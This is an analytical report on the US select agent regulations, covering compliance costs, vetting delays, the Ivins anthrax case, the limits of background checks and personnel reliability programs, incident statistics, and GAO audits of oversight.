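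The 2017 rule burdened laboratories in a different way. Researchers often kill a pathogen so that they can study its remains outside high containment and free of the select agent rules. After Defense Department laboratories turned out to have shipped anthrax samples that might still have been alive, the program required institutions to use killing procedures that they had validated in-house. The rule did not explicitly require anyone to repeat old experiments, but inspectors could ask for the validation data, so in practice laboratories had to generate it.

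Validating inactivation procedures for two agents that need only moderate containment cost about $100,000. For laboratories with several agents and multiple procedures for each, the cost reached several million dollars. Validation took weeks for bacteria and many months for viruses, partly because the chemicals that inactivate a virus also poison the cells used to test for surviving virus. Researchers therefore have to dilute the sample before testing it, which makes it harder to show that no live virus remains.

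The program set no numerical standard and encouraged institutions to make the remaining risk "as low as realistically possible". Several institutions' biosafety committees did not know what inspectors would accept, so they either withheld approval or applied extremely strict standards of their own. Nearly a year after the rule appeared, multiple virus laboratories still had no approved procedure, so their inactivated samples had to stay in containment.

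### Waiting and record-keeping

According to Berger and colleagues, the FBI check takes between one and a few months for a US citizen. It can take much longer for a foreigner, because the necessary records are often hard to obtain. Laboratories that work at the highest containment level may add their own requirements, though some institutions ask only for the FBI check. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) reports that the added medical and behavioural screening takes one to two months or longer, and that a federal background investigation takes 3 to 24 months. The upper end presumably reflects top secret clearances, which the select agent rules do not require.

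Until their check is complete, new employees may enter the laboratory only with a constant escort, and so can do little or no select agent work. When HHS was preparing the 2005 rule, some researchers asked for deadlines, or for permission to let people work under direct supervision if their check took more than ten working days. HHS refused in the Federal Register (2005), because the law did not allow access before the check was complete. HHS did drop a requirement to report every change in a laboratory protocol, and it let one registration cover several buildings if a single responsible official could manage them all.

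Delays are especially awkward for university scientists because their grants run on a fixed schedule. According to Berger and colleagues, a grant holder cannot carry more than 25% of a year's costs into the next year, and only the first one-year extension is automatic. A laboratory that waits half a year for its new postdoctoral researcher may have to explain both the unspent money and the missing results.

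People with access have to keep records. For each stock in long-term storage, the records Jonsson and colleagues describe include the building, room, freezer, shelf and box, along with who took it out, why, and when it went back. Researchers complained about the tedium of this in a 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Morse summarises the other main complaints as the cost of security upgrades, bureaucracy and barriers to international collaboration.

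In 2015, a federal committee tried to limit the inventory work. It advised that laboratories should account for identifiable items, such as vials, but not measure how much agent each one contains, according to the National Academies' *Research with Select Agents and Toxins* (2016). Thawing a frozen sample to measure its volume can ruin it. The committee also wanted more consistent inspections. Laboratories told Berger's team that inspectors sometimes interpreted the same regulation differently from one year to the next, so staff had to rewrite plans and protocols that had already passed. Safety offices at several institutions hired more people to handle the 2012 requirements, and the new staff have been busy ever since.

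### A ten-person laboratory

A rough calculation shows how vetting and waiting compare. Take a university laboratory with ten people who all need Tier 1 access. Eight already have it, and two are new hires who are US citizens. The assumptions are:

- Vetting costs $2,000 each time. In the low case, existing staff go through it once every three years, when their FBI approval expires. In the high case they go through it every year.
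- The FBI check takes one month in the low case and three in the high case.
- Health and behavioural screening takes one month alongside the FBI check in the low case, and two further months after it in the high case.
- An employee costs $6,000 a month and does no useful work while waiting.

The salary and the frequency of vetting are guesses. The other figures come from Berger and colleagues and from Shurtleff and colleagues, with "a few months" taken as three.

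| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting eight existing staff | $5,300 | $16,000 |
| Vetting two new hires | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Working months lost to waiting | 2 | 10 |
| Pay for those months | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $21,300 | $80,000 |

The lost months are 2% to 8% of the laboratory's 120 working months in the year. Waiting costs more than vetting in both cases, but the last assumption overstates the cost of waiting, because new staff usually spend some of that time learning procedures in an ordinary laboratory. If half the waiting time is useful, waiting costs $6,000 compared with $9,300 for vetting in the low case, and $30,000 compared with $20,000 for vetting in the high case.

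The example leaves out equipment and the head of the laboratory's time. A head who spends 20–25% of their time on administration loses 2.4 to 3 months every year, even when nobody new arrives. With a single foreign hire who waited a year, the laboratory would lose more working months than it does with both Americans together in the high case. Some select agent laboratories have stopped hiring foreigners because they cannot afford to pay people during such a long wait.

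### Who paid

The same requirement could be a minor expense for one institution and lead another to give up select agents, depending mostly on whether the institution could get someone else to pay. Berger and colleagues describe roughly the following pattern.

| Institution | Who paid for security and vetting | What it tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract research firms | Their clients, through higher fees | Stay registered |
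| Drug and vaccine companies | Mostly the government, through its contracts | Hire contract firms to do the work |
| Federal and national containment laboratories | The government, for physical security | Stay registered |
| Universities | The university itself, from overheads | Limit the number of people with access, or leave |
| Public health laboratories | Their own budgets, with a little CDC grant money | Give up Tier 1 agents, or leave |
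| Veterinary diagnostic laboratories | Their own budgets, with no federal grants for upkeep | Give up Tier 1 agents, or leave |

Contract research firms run experiments for other companies, such as testing whether a vaccine protects animals from anthrax. At least one large company closed some of its own select agent laboratories and outsourced the work. Companies developing drugs and vaccines against select agents get most of their money from government contracts, so the government ends up paying the extra fees. This protects industry, but unless the biodefense budget grows, higher security costs mean that the government buys less research.

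Universities usually paid for security and vetting from overheads, the part of their income that covers shared costs such as buildings and administration, but research budgets sometimes paid too. In the Sandia survey of 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research money for required security upgrades. Research budgets also paid for the 2017 validation work, since it consisted of experiments. This spending would contribute to the fall in papers per million dollars, though nobody has measured how much.

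Public health and veterinary laboratories had an additional problem with their layout. A university can move its Tier 1 work into one room and limit who goes in. Many diagnostic laboratories have open, shared spaces where the same staff test for many diseases, so they would have to enrol nearly everyone in the vetting program. One large veterinary laboratory, which often hired the spouses of foreign students as technicians, decided not to seek registration, partly because the checks for foreigners took so long.

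Berger and colleagues conclude that cost was a major factor in many decisions to leave the program. The program's annual reports partly support this. They record 27 withdrawals in 2015 and 16 in 2016, and the reasons institutions gave included reducing the administrative burden, changing their research focus and moving the work elsewhere. But institutions that paid their own compliance costs did not leave noticeably faster than the rest after 2015. Perhaps most of the laboratories that could not afford to comply had already left. Berger's team heard that many laboratories let their registrations lapse after the 2005 rule and that more left after 2012.

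### Work that did not happen

Compliance reduced visits by outside scientists early on. A scientist's FBI approval can transfer to another registered entity, but the home institution's own vetting generally does not. Most institutions make visitors join the host's vetting program even if they already belong to one at home, because the host is liable if something goes wrong. The process is slow and expensive enough that multiple research institutions have ended their visitor programs or cut them drastically, including for agents outside Tier 1. Without a visitor who knows a technique, the host has to learn it from scratch or drop that line of research. Visits would also be the obvious solution for scientists whose own universities have given up their registration.

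Other researchers changed what they studied. Many who worked on the SARS coronavirus closed their programs when the CDC listed it as a select agent in 2012, much as commenters had predicted. One of them knew the paperwork from working with another select agent and moved to unlisted pathogens mainly to avoid it. Some kept working on select agents but used weakened or related strains for part of their research, and those results may not hold for the real pathogen. Graduate students who work on select agents take one to two years longer than average to finish their degrees.

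Some of the lost work was diagnostic. Unregistered veterinary laboratories may test samples under the exemption, but they must document anything they find within seven days, which could be a lot during an outbreak. Some laboratories stopped testing for select agents because of the time involved and the penalties for mistakes. According to the National Academies, hospital laboratories routinely destroy fresh samples of listed pathogens because they lack the resources to transfer them legally, leaving researchers with few recent strains to study.

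Several universities had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years but were still hiring people to study tuberculosis, which also needs a high-containment laboratory but is not on the select agent list. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that the problem is specific to select agents. That seems right, but select agent research also had its own funding problems. Biodefense funding had been flat for years, and in 2014 the National Institutes of Health stopped funding its regional biodefense research centres. Money may be part of the reason so few select agent researchers were hired, as it may be for the fall in registrations.

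*Brucella* is a clearer case, because some of the obstacles were legal and more money would not have removed them. APHIS acknowledged that the restrictions ruled out vaccine trials in which vaccinated animals mix with naturally infected ones. State veterinarians and livestock producers had been asking for better vaccines, and APHIS noted that the limits on research raised governments' and farmers' costs of managing the disease. Costs like these would not appear in any count of what laboratories spend on compliance.

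Even a fairly light review can lead researchers to stop using an agent if they have an alternative. Since 2014, federally funded research with certain agents has needed a separate review for possible misuse. This requirement covers botulinum toxin even in amounts too small for the select agent rules. Most institutions spent little on the review beyond staff time. But at two universities that tracked these small amounts, 5 of 10 investigators at one and 9 of 10 at the other gave up the toxin because of the policy. They had been using it as a research tool, and they either found a substitute or changed their experiments. Safety staff suspected that so many gave it up because, unlike select agent researchers, they weren't used to this kind of regulation.

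## Did background checks and monitoring reduce the risk from insiders?

No public evidence shows that vetting has ever stopped an insider from misusing a select agent. The man whom the FBI blames for the 2001 anthrax letters almost certainly passed the FBI records check required of everyone with access. Monitoring by colleagues and managers is more likely to catch someone like him, but it depends on people reporting themselves and each other, which they are less willing to do if they think a report could end a career.

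### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to news organisations and members of Congress, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The investigation lasted about eight years, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The Justice Department identified the mailer as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland since 1980. He died of an apparently deliberate overdose in July 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so the case never went to trial.

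PBS's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax* describes the evidence against Ivins as largely circumstantial. Prosecutors considered a genetic link the most direct part. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) examined the science. According to CBS News' *Panel*, a March 2011 news report, the council's scientists found the spores in the letters consistent with those in Ivins's research flask but did not consider the link definitive, so the spores could have come from somewhere else.

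A second review examined Ivins's mental health. The chief judge of the federal district court in Washington authorised it in 2009, and the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of nine people, most of them psychiatrists, carried it out with access to his medical records going back to 1978. Ivins came across in public as a harmless eccentric, but about a year before the Army hired him he had revealed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist. Ryan (2011), in *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable*, mentions severe psychological problems and an obsession with a sorority.

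Ivins left his psychiatric history off his medical forms. But he gave the psychiatrist's name on disclosure forms, and the Army's background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel found that privacy law did not prevent them from doing so, because he had signed several waivers. Clinicians who treated him also failed to report significant things they knew. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance, and therefore from access to anthrax, before and after the letters were mailed.

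The panel had the benefit of hindsight, since it read Ivins's file after the FBI had named him. Its chairman had also advised the FBI during the investigation. The Hospitalist points out that ethical guidelines for psychologists who consult with law enforcement warn against such dual roles because they can bias an opinion. That is a good reason to discount the panel's view that the psychiatric records support the case against Ivins. It matters much less for the finding about vetting, because the investigators failed to call the psychiatrist whether or not Ivins sent the letters.

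### What the records check finds

Today's check would probably not have stopped him either. The statute, as published by FindLaw, has the Attorney General search electronic government databases for the "sole purpose" of learning whether a person falls into one of the prohibited categories. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, lists the databases. They cover criminal histories, wanted persons, terrorist watchlists, the FBI's own case files and immigration records for foreign-born applicants, but they do not contain psychiatrists' notes.

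Most mental illness would not disqualify someone even if the FBI knew about it. On mental health grounds, the statute bars only people who have been formally found incapacitated or committed to an institution. *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on laboratory security, says the statute does not affect people who have depression or bipolar disorder, are in voluntary treatment, or were once hospitalized voluntarily. Ivins apparently had no disqualifying record in 2001. He kept his access after the check became compulsory in 2003, so he must have passed it. He was involuntarily committed in 2008, and Reynolds quotes the panel's view that nothing else prevented a mass shooting. The commitment would have made him a restricted person, but it came nearly seven years after the letters.

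The background check turns away very few people. The table combines the National Academies' early totals with figures from the Federal Select Agent Program's annual reports for 2023 and 2024. For those two years, the number of decisions is approvals plus restricted persons.

| Period | People refused | Decisions | Share refused | Appeals | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2009 | 192 | 31,349 | 0.6% | 58 | 22 |
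| 2023 | 17 | 2,813 | 0.6% | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 4,228 | 0.4% | 4 | 0 |

The refusal rate fell in 2024 because the program granted 50% more approvals than in 2023 while refusing about as many people. Approvals may have risen because three-year renewals come in waves, so the lower rate does not mean that the applicants were more suitable. Renewals also lower the rate in every year, since those people have passed before, so the rate for first-time applicants is presumably higher. In the early years an appeal could only correct a factual error, so about one refusal in nine was a mistake.

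Immigration status was the most common reason in 2024, but in 2023 it was a criminal conviction. Over the two years together, 14 of the 35 restricted persons had disqualifying convictions, 12 were in the country illegally and six had a formal finding of mental incapacity, including one who also had a conviction. Three were unlawful drug users and one was under indictment. None was on the list for belonging to a terrorist organisation or for being a national of a state sponsor of terrorism. (These counts may leave out people whom the program refused because an agency suspected them of something.)

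NSABB took the low refusal rate as a sign that employers were already rejecting unsuitable candidates, or that the prospect of a check discouraged such candidates from applying. The National Academies replied that the same figures could mean the check was too lenient. Nobody knows how many dangerous people apply, so the refusal rate cannot show which explanation is right.

The check works well for what databases record. It can find a fugitive or a convicted felon at low cost, and it continues after approval. The FBI receives an automatic notice when police arrest and fingerprint an approved person, and by 2009 it had also begun running all approved people's names through selected databases about every six months. But the check cannot find a person with a clean record who has bad intentions, or someone whose personal crisis never involves the police. For drug use that never led to a conviction,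 it relies mainly on the applicant answering a question on a form truthfully.

Adding more databases to the background check would probably not help much. The National Academies found that it already used at least as many as other federal screening. They considered adding credit histories, since spies have often worked for money, but there is no obvious level of debt at which to refuse someone, and many young scientists have large student loans. The motives of spies also change, so a test designed around the spies of the 1980s would have missed most of the later ones. In a study of about 170 Americans who committed espionage between 1947 and 2007, money was the only motive for 74% of the 1980s group, but for only 7% (one person) after that.

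### Judging suitability

Since the 2012 rule, institutions with Tier 1 agents have also had to make their own assessment of each person. The rules set out the stages, which Morse summarises, but institutions decide most of the content.

The first stage is a review before the person gets access. The 2012 rule does not prescribe particular tests. NSABB had recommended checking a candidate's credentials and work history, phoning previous employers instead of relying on letters of reference, and searching public records of scientific misconduct and lost professional licences. Maximum-containment laboratories may do much more. Shurtleff and colleagues describe a full physical examination, urine tests for drugs and alcohol, and a behavioural health screening. Some staff also undergo a federal investigation covering finances, foreign contacts and emotional health.

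Once approved, the person joins an occupational health program, and the institution keeps assessing their suitability for as long as they have access. The responsible official has to coordinate with safety and security staff and share relevant information with them. This matters because a supervisor may notice erratic behaviour while the security office notices odd working hours, and neither sign would mean much alone.

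The continuing assessment depends heavily on reports from staff. Anyone whose judgement is impaired by medication, illness or a divorce is supposed to say so and temporarily stop working with select agents. Colleagues are supposed to report worrying behaviour. NSABB wanted institutions to tell everyone in advance what to report and to whom, to protect people who report in good faith, and to guard against frivolous or vindictive reports. It also wanted a clear route for complaints about senior scientists, since students may be reluctant to report their supervisors.

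The institution must brief its staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and it must have a procedure for telling the police or the FBI about anything that may be criminal. The responsible official can restrict or withdraw a person's access at any time, even if the FBI has not found a disqualifying record.

It is hard to say whether this would have stopped Ivins. A conscientious reviewer could have phoned his psychiatrist, but the Army's investigators had her name and Ivins's permission, and did not call her. Most universities have less experience with such investigations than the Army does. The continuing assessment would have given people around Ivins more chances to raise concerns, which might have helped if any of them had seen the side of him that he showed in therapy.

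### The 2009 argument over reliability programs

After the FBI named Ivins, the government considered requiring a formal personnel reliability program at every select agent laboratory. These programs come from nuclear and chemical weapons work. They can include psychological tests, polygraphs, credit checks, random drug tests and a review of complete medical records, with repeat assessments for as long as someone has access. NSABB advised against a national requirement in May 2009.

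The board mainly argued that the tests had not been shown to work. Psychological testing often detects major mental illness but is extremely bad at identifying malevolent intent. Credit checks were "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors. Medical examinations are useful for safety, but there was no evidence that they protect against insiders. Even when a test produced information, the board found no objective way to use it to decide whether to trust someone.

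The board also thought a program could do harm. The most talented young scientists have other options and might choose a field with fewer intrusions, and research might move abroad. Scientists who stayed could become isolated from other scientists, which might increase the insider risk. The board judged that the insider risk was very likely small and that a national program could well do more damage than an insider would.

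The criticism of the tests is convincing, but the estimate of the risk is less so. The government had not briefed the board on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, so the board judged the insider threat without the details of the most important American case. The working group also included people who ran or studied the kind of laboratories that would have to comply, among them Casadevall and Relman, who have argued elsewhere that the select agent rules hinder useful research. These members had more reason than most people to notice the burdens of compliance, though that doesn't make them wrong.

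The board also accepted weaker evidence for the alternative it preferred. It recommended engaged leadership and a culture of responsibility because many of the people it consulted said these were the best defence. It had rejected roughly the same kind of support as insufficient for psychological tests.

The National Academies agreed with much of NSABB's case. They found no test that could reliably screen out a terrorist, and cited research in which mental illness was no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. They also found no clear evidence that intrusive vetting affects how successful applicants later behave, though experts in personnel screening have long worried that it could leave even these people disgruntled. They warned that a test can make an institution complacent and lead it to relax its other precautions. But they were more optimistic about monitoring.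 Studies of espionage, fraud, and violence at work and in schools suggest that spontaneous acts are rare. Most perpetrators move gradually from an idea to an action and give signs along the way that trained colleagues can notice.

This is the best answer to NSABB, because monitoring does not require predicting years in advance who will become dangerous. Its weakness is that the studies mostly look back at known attackers. They show that these people often gave warning signs, but not how many others gave the same signs and never hurt anyone.

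The government took a position between the two. Its 2012 rule went further than NSABB had wanted by making suitability assessments compulsory, but it did so only for Tier 1 agents and did not impose a standard set of tests.

### One person in 10,000

The difficulty with any screening test is that dangerous insiders are so rare. Suppose that one person in a workforce of 10,000 intends to cause harm, which is close to the 8,902 people with access at the end of 2024. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. On average, the results would be:

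| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Intends harm (1 person) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Everyone else (9,999 people) | 100 | 9,899 |

The test flags about 101 people, and at most one of them is dangerous. The chance that a flagged person intends harm is 0.8 ÷ 100.8, or about 0.8%. An employer that dismissed everyone it flagged would lose 100 innocent people and still have a one-in-five chance of keeping the dangerous one.

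Real tests are probably much less accurate than this. The National Academies give an example from an earlier study of the polygraph, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, or 16% of them. Setting the test to fail only about 40 loyal employees would let eight of the spies through. In the first example, a false alarm rate of 16% would put 1,600 innocent people under suspicion, along with at most one guilty person.

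These numbers are a strong reason not to use a test to decide who keeps their job, but a weaker reason not to use it to decide whom to look at more closely. In the first example, someone who is flagged is about eighty times as likely to be dangerous as the average employee (0.8% versus 0.01%), and an institution with 10,000 employees could manage discreet conversations with the 100 or so people flagged. A second test of the same quality, given only to those people, would on average flag about 0.64 dangerous people and one innocent person. That assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because an anxious but harmless person may well fail both.

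The quality of the information matters more than the number of tests. Flagging everyone who has seen a psychiatrist would flag a great many harmless scientists, but presumably far fewer have revealed the kind of things Ivins told his. The behavioural panel did not try to generalise from him, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of its members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

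### Did monitoring prevent anything?

No one has publicly reported that monitoring stopped an attack. The Federal Select Agent Program notified the FBI of 14 security matters in 2024. Nine were losses of material, nearly all of them record-keeping problems, and two involved agents found in places or inventories where they did not belong. The others concerned a trespasser who did not reach the registered rooms, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email. The program made 16 notifications in 2023, and the FBI considered seven for criminal investigation. One involved a person who had applied for access despite a possible disqualification on an earlier application. None of the descriptions mentions a plot by an insider.

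These reports might never record a prevented attack, though. If a laboratory quietly moves a troubled employee to other work, nobody will know whether that person would have done any harm. The panel believed that Ivins's psychiatric commitment stopped him from carrying out a shooting, which does show that acting on a warning can prevent violence. But the commitment came about through his psychiatric treatment, and the shooting would not have involved a pathogen.

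The absence of another attack is weak evidence that vetting works, too. The program has recorded no illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. But if insider attacks would happen once every 30 years on average without any vetting, there would still be a 48% chance of none in the 22 years to the end of 2024 (e^(−22/30) ≈ 0.48).

The effects on trust are no better documented. Most reports of them come from public consultations in 2009, before suitability assessments became compulsory, and so are largely predictions. Speakers at NSABB's meeting feared that having to tell the government about every restriction on someone's access would damage careers and undermine trust within laboratories. They also disliked the "two-person rule", under which nobody works with an agent alone, mainly because small laboratories lack the staff for it.

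Staff may be more willing to report safety problems than security problems. The National Academies questioned whether people would keep admitting mistakes once a report could lead to a criminal investigation. They noted that industry normally lets people return to safety-sensitive jobs after treatment, and suggested that laboratories should let staff seek help without ending their careers. Two government hotlines let anyone report safety or security concerns about select agents confidentially, but together they have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. There may be little to report, or people may raise their concerns within their own institution or keep quiet.

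The wording of the records check may also have discouraged candour. In 2009, many scientists did not understand what the form meant by "mental defective", and some worried that ordinary psychiatric treatment or their sexual orientation could count against them. Neither was grounds for refusal, but a scientist who believes they will lose their job if they admit to depression has a strong reason to hide it and may avoid treatment.

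## Did the rules make pathogens more secure?

The rules made it much easier to find out who holds a select agent, and to prosecute someone who holds one illegally. Nobody knows whether the rules prevented an attack. Laboratories reported no thefts in any of the years covered below, but serious thefts were probably rare before the rules as well, and laboratories could not have reported thefts they didn't notice. Most of the failures that have come to light since 2003 were mistakes. In the best-known case, the Defense Department shipped samples of live anthrax bacteria that it believed were dead.

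### Thefts, losses and releases

*Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) analysed 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010. Morse counts 639 reports of releases, 88 of losses and none of thefts. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, a shipment of the fungus that causes valley fever. The FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the shipment during processing.

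Laboratories made 3,412 transfers in that period, so about 0.03% ended in a confirmed loss. This is probably the most reliable number in the record, because the sender and the recipient both expect the package to arrive and would notice if it didn't.

The table also includes later figures for 2015, from the Federal Select Agent Program (2016), and for 2019, from an official report to Congress quoted by Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group.

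| Year | Thefts | Losses | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010, yearly average | 0 | 13 | 91 |
| 2015 | 0 | 12 | 233 |
| 2016 | 0 | 9 | 196 |
| 2019 | 0 | 13 | 219 |
| 2023 | 0 | 8 | 215 |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 |

The Federal Select Agent Program also recorded no thefts in 2017. The 2015 figures are for "potential" losses and releases, and 32 of that year's 233 reports turned out not to meet the definition of a release.

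Most releases are less dramatic than they sound. In one official breakdown that Judicial Watch published, 138 of 193 releases happened because someone handled an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Another 22 involved failures of personal protective equipment, ten involved needle sticks or similar injuries, and four involved escaped animals.

Most releases also happen in laboratories that the program does not register. In 2024, unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Many were presumably hospital and diagnostic laboratories that had opened a patient's sample without knowing what was in it. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 worked at unregistered institutions, and none became ill.

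The year before, one worker at an unregistered institution caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, through a cut while dissecting an infected animal outdoors. The worker recovered fully.

Releases at registered entities fell slightly, from 87 in 2023 to 83 in 2024, while those at unregistered ones rose from 128 to 190. The yearly total is therefore a poor measure of how well the rules work. The number of people per institution who needed medical attention is a better one. In 2024 it was below two at registered entities and nearly five at unregistered ones. We would expect this difference if containment keeps bystanders away, although a laboratory that knows it is handling plague would be more careful under any rules.

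The FBI investigated all 12 losses from 2015 and put them down to errors in the records or to samples that staff had sterilised as waste by mistake. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because nobody can produce a vial that was sterilised as waste, so some of these findings presumably rest on what staff remembered.

### Twenty years without a theft

The calculation for insider attacks also works for thefts. Without the rules, someone might divert a select agent for a seriously harmful purpose once a decade on average. If that were the rate and the rules had no effect, the chance of a 20-year period like this one with no such diversion would be e^(−20/10), or 13.5%.

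The table gives the chance of 20 years without a known diversion if the rules had no effect. That chance depends heavily on the assumed rate of diversion and on the share that would be noticed.

| Average rate without the rules | If every diversion comes to light | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| One every 5 years | 2% | 14% |
| One every 10 years | 14% | 37% |
| One every 20 years | 37% | 61% |
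| One every 50 years | 67% | 82% |

Someone might start with even odds that the rules are either perfect or useless. If diversions would otherwise happen once a decade and always come to light, 20 years without one should raise their confidence that the rules are perfect to 88%. If the rate is one every 50 years, it should rise only to 60%. This framing is generous to the rules because it leaves out the possibility that they only partly work. Rules that halved a rate of one diversion per decade would still have a 37% chance of 20 years without one, so that record would be less than three times as likely under them as under useless rules.

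The years before registration became compulsory are a poor guide to the true rate of serious cases. There were two in under ten years: Harris bought his plague bacteria in 1995, and the anthrax letters followed in 2001. At that rate, 20 quiet years would be very unlikely unless something had improved. But Congress passed the select agent laws because of these two cases, so the years just before the laws were bound to look unusually bad, and comparing later years with them gives the rules too much credit. Two cases are also very few to base a rate on.

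There is no good comparison group for judging whether the rules worked. The tuberculosis bacterium is dangerous and scientists study it in similar laboratories, but because it is not a select agent, nobody has to report its theft to the program. Other countries offer a rough comparison. Morse notes that most have never had to respond to a bioterrorism incident. Germany did not pass new biosecurity laws after its anthrax hoaxes in 2001. A long period without an attack is therefore normal under many kinds of rules, although the United States may be a more attractive target than most countries.

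### Incidents that nobody reported

The program learns about most incidents only when a laboratory reports them, and there is good evidence that many laboratories failed to do so in the early years. The HHS and USDA programs received 83 reports between February 2003 and December 2006, or about 21 a year. If Henkel's team counted incidents in roughly the same way, at least 644 of their 727 reports must have arrived between 2007 and 2010, or about 160 a year.

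Most of the eightfold increase in reported incidents probably came from laboratories reporting the kind of incident they had previously kept to themselves. The number of high-containment laboratories was also growing rapidly at the time, as GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) describes.

Events at Texas A&M University may have helped to change their minds. In February 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber for experiments with airborne *Brucella*. The university did not report the infection to CDC until April 2007, after a watchdog group had begun requesting its records. It had also failed to report that blood tests on three other workers showed signs of exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. CDC halted the university's select agent research that summer, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

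The fine gave institutions a strong reason to report problems, whereas Thomas Butler's prosecution had given researchers a reason not to. But outsiders brought the case to light. Neither the reporting requirement nor routine inspections had exposed it in the 14 months after the infection.

Underreporting may have continued. *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), a review by the HHS inspector general, found that nearly 75% of the entities CDC oversaw reported no theft, loss or release between 2013 and 2015. CDC officials worried that an entity that reported nothing for several years might pose more of a risk than one that reported incidents.

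A rough calculation shows why the number of entities reporting no releases might be suspicious. Registered entities have recently reported a little over 80 releases a year. If the 275 entities in the review had reported 80 a year, and all had been equally likely to have an accident, about 42% would have reported none in three years (e^(−240/275) ≈ 0.42). The actual share was much higher. Differences in risk must explain part of the gap, because a large university has far more chances for an accident than a public health laboratory that rarely handles its stored pathogens. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap remains after accounting for those differences.

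Some incidents go unreported because the laboratory doesn't know about them. In 2015, routine annual blood tests showed that three laboratory workers had been infected at some point, although nobody knew of an accident that could explain the infections. Without the tests, they would not have appeared in the figures.

### Live anthrax

In May 2015 the Defense Department announced that it had accidentally sent samples containing live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in the United States and overseas. GAO (2016) attributes the shipments to inadequate procedures for killing the bacteria.

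The Defense Department thought these samples were dead, and therefore exempt from the rules, so it had no reason to treat them as select agents when it shipped them. This means the low rate of confirmed losses among approved transfers doesn't show how often this kind of failure happens. The safeguards against theft were also irrelevant, because nobody was trying to steal the samples and staff with proper access sent them out.

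The shipments were part of a wider problem, and the government did not know how large it was. GAO's audit *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined cases in which a laboratory had failed to kill a pathogen completely. The program counted 10 between 2003 and 2015. Auditors found another 11, so the program had initially missed at least half, partly because its reporting form had no question about this type of incident.

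That is the closest we have to a measurement of how much the official figures leave out. It concerns mistakes, so it does not show how many thefts go unnoticed, but half is a reasonable share to try in the earlier calculation. If the underlying rate is one diversion per decade and the rules have no effect, assuming that half go unnoticed raises the chance of 20 years without a detected diversion from 14% to 37%.

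Since 2003, the known harm and near misses have come overwhelmingly from errors that led to laboratory exposures, a few infections, and shipments of live bacteria labelled as dead. None of these errors has killed a laboratory worker in the regulated system, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and one deliberate release could easily do more harm than two decades of accidents, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to where the greatest danger lies.

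### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly raised some of the same concerns. In 2009, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* warned that parts of the oversight system relied on institutions to monitor themselves and report their own incidents. It added that nobody had evaluated the cost, effectiveness or impact of the personnel reliability programs that some laboratories had introduced since 2001.

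Oversight of the government's own laboratories was weak. Another audit, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (March 2016), checked whether eight federal departments and 15 of their agencies had policies for managing dangerous biological agents that covered six basic elements, such as training, inventory control and incident reporting. Five departments and nine agencies had incomplete policies, and three departments and five agencies had no policies. Only one agency, and no department, had complete policies. At five of the departments, senior officials did not routinely see the results of laboratory inspections.

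A more awkward problem was that the government was policing itself. HHS helps run the select agent program through CDC, and it also has its own laboratories. The August 2016 audit found that the program had referred some failures to kill pathogens for further investigation, but not two at HHS in 2014. The program had no consistent written criteria for deciding which cases to refer, so favouritism would be difficult to rule out, though these cases don't prove it.

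GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the Federal Select Agent Program was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw and had not assessed the risks this created. Some experts and laboratory representatives also feared that the program's inspections were missing the most dangerous work, because it had never formally determined which activities carried the highest risk.

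The agencies accepted most of this criticism and acted on it:

| Audit | Recommendations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016, policies at federal laboratories | 33 | 29 carried out, 1 closed without full action, 3 still open in April 2025 |
| August 2016, failures to kill pathogens | 6 | All carried out |
| October 2017, oversight by the program | 11 | All carried out |

Since November 2017 the reporting form has listed failed inactivation as a type of incident, and the program now has written criteria for referring violations. Under a December 2017 procedure, CDC and APHIS lead the inspections of each other's laboratories. They had already agreed to do this, but GAO wanted controls to make sure they kept to it. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations about independence.

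By September 2020 the program was also using risk scores to schedule inspections. Each entity gets one score based on its size, its agents and other details of its registration, and another based on past violations. These scores are a sensible way to decide which institutions to visit, but GAO had asked which activities were the most dangerous. A small laboratory with no past violations might score low even if it was running an unusually risky experiment.

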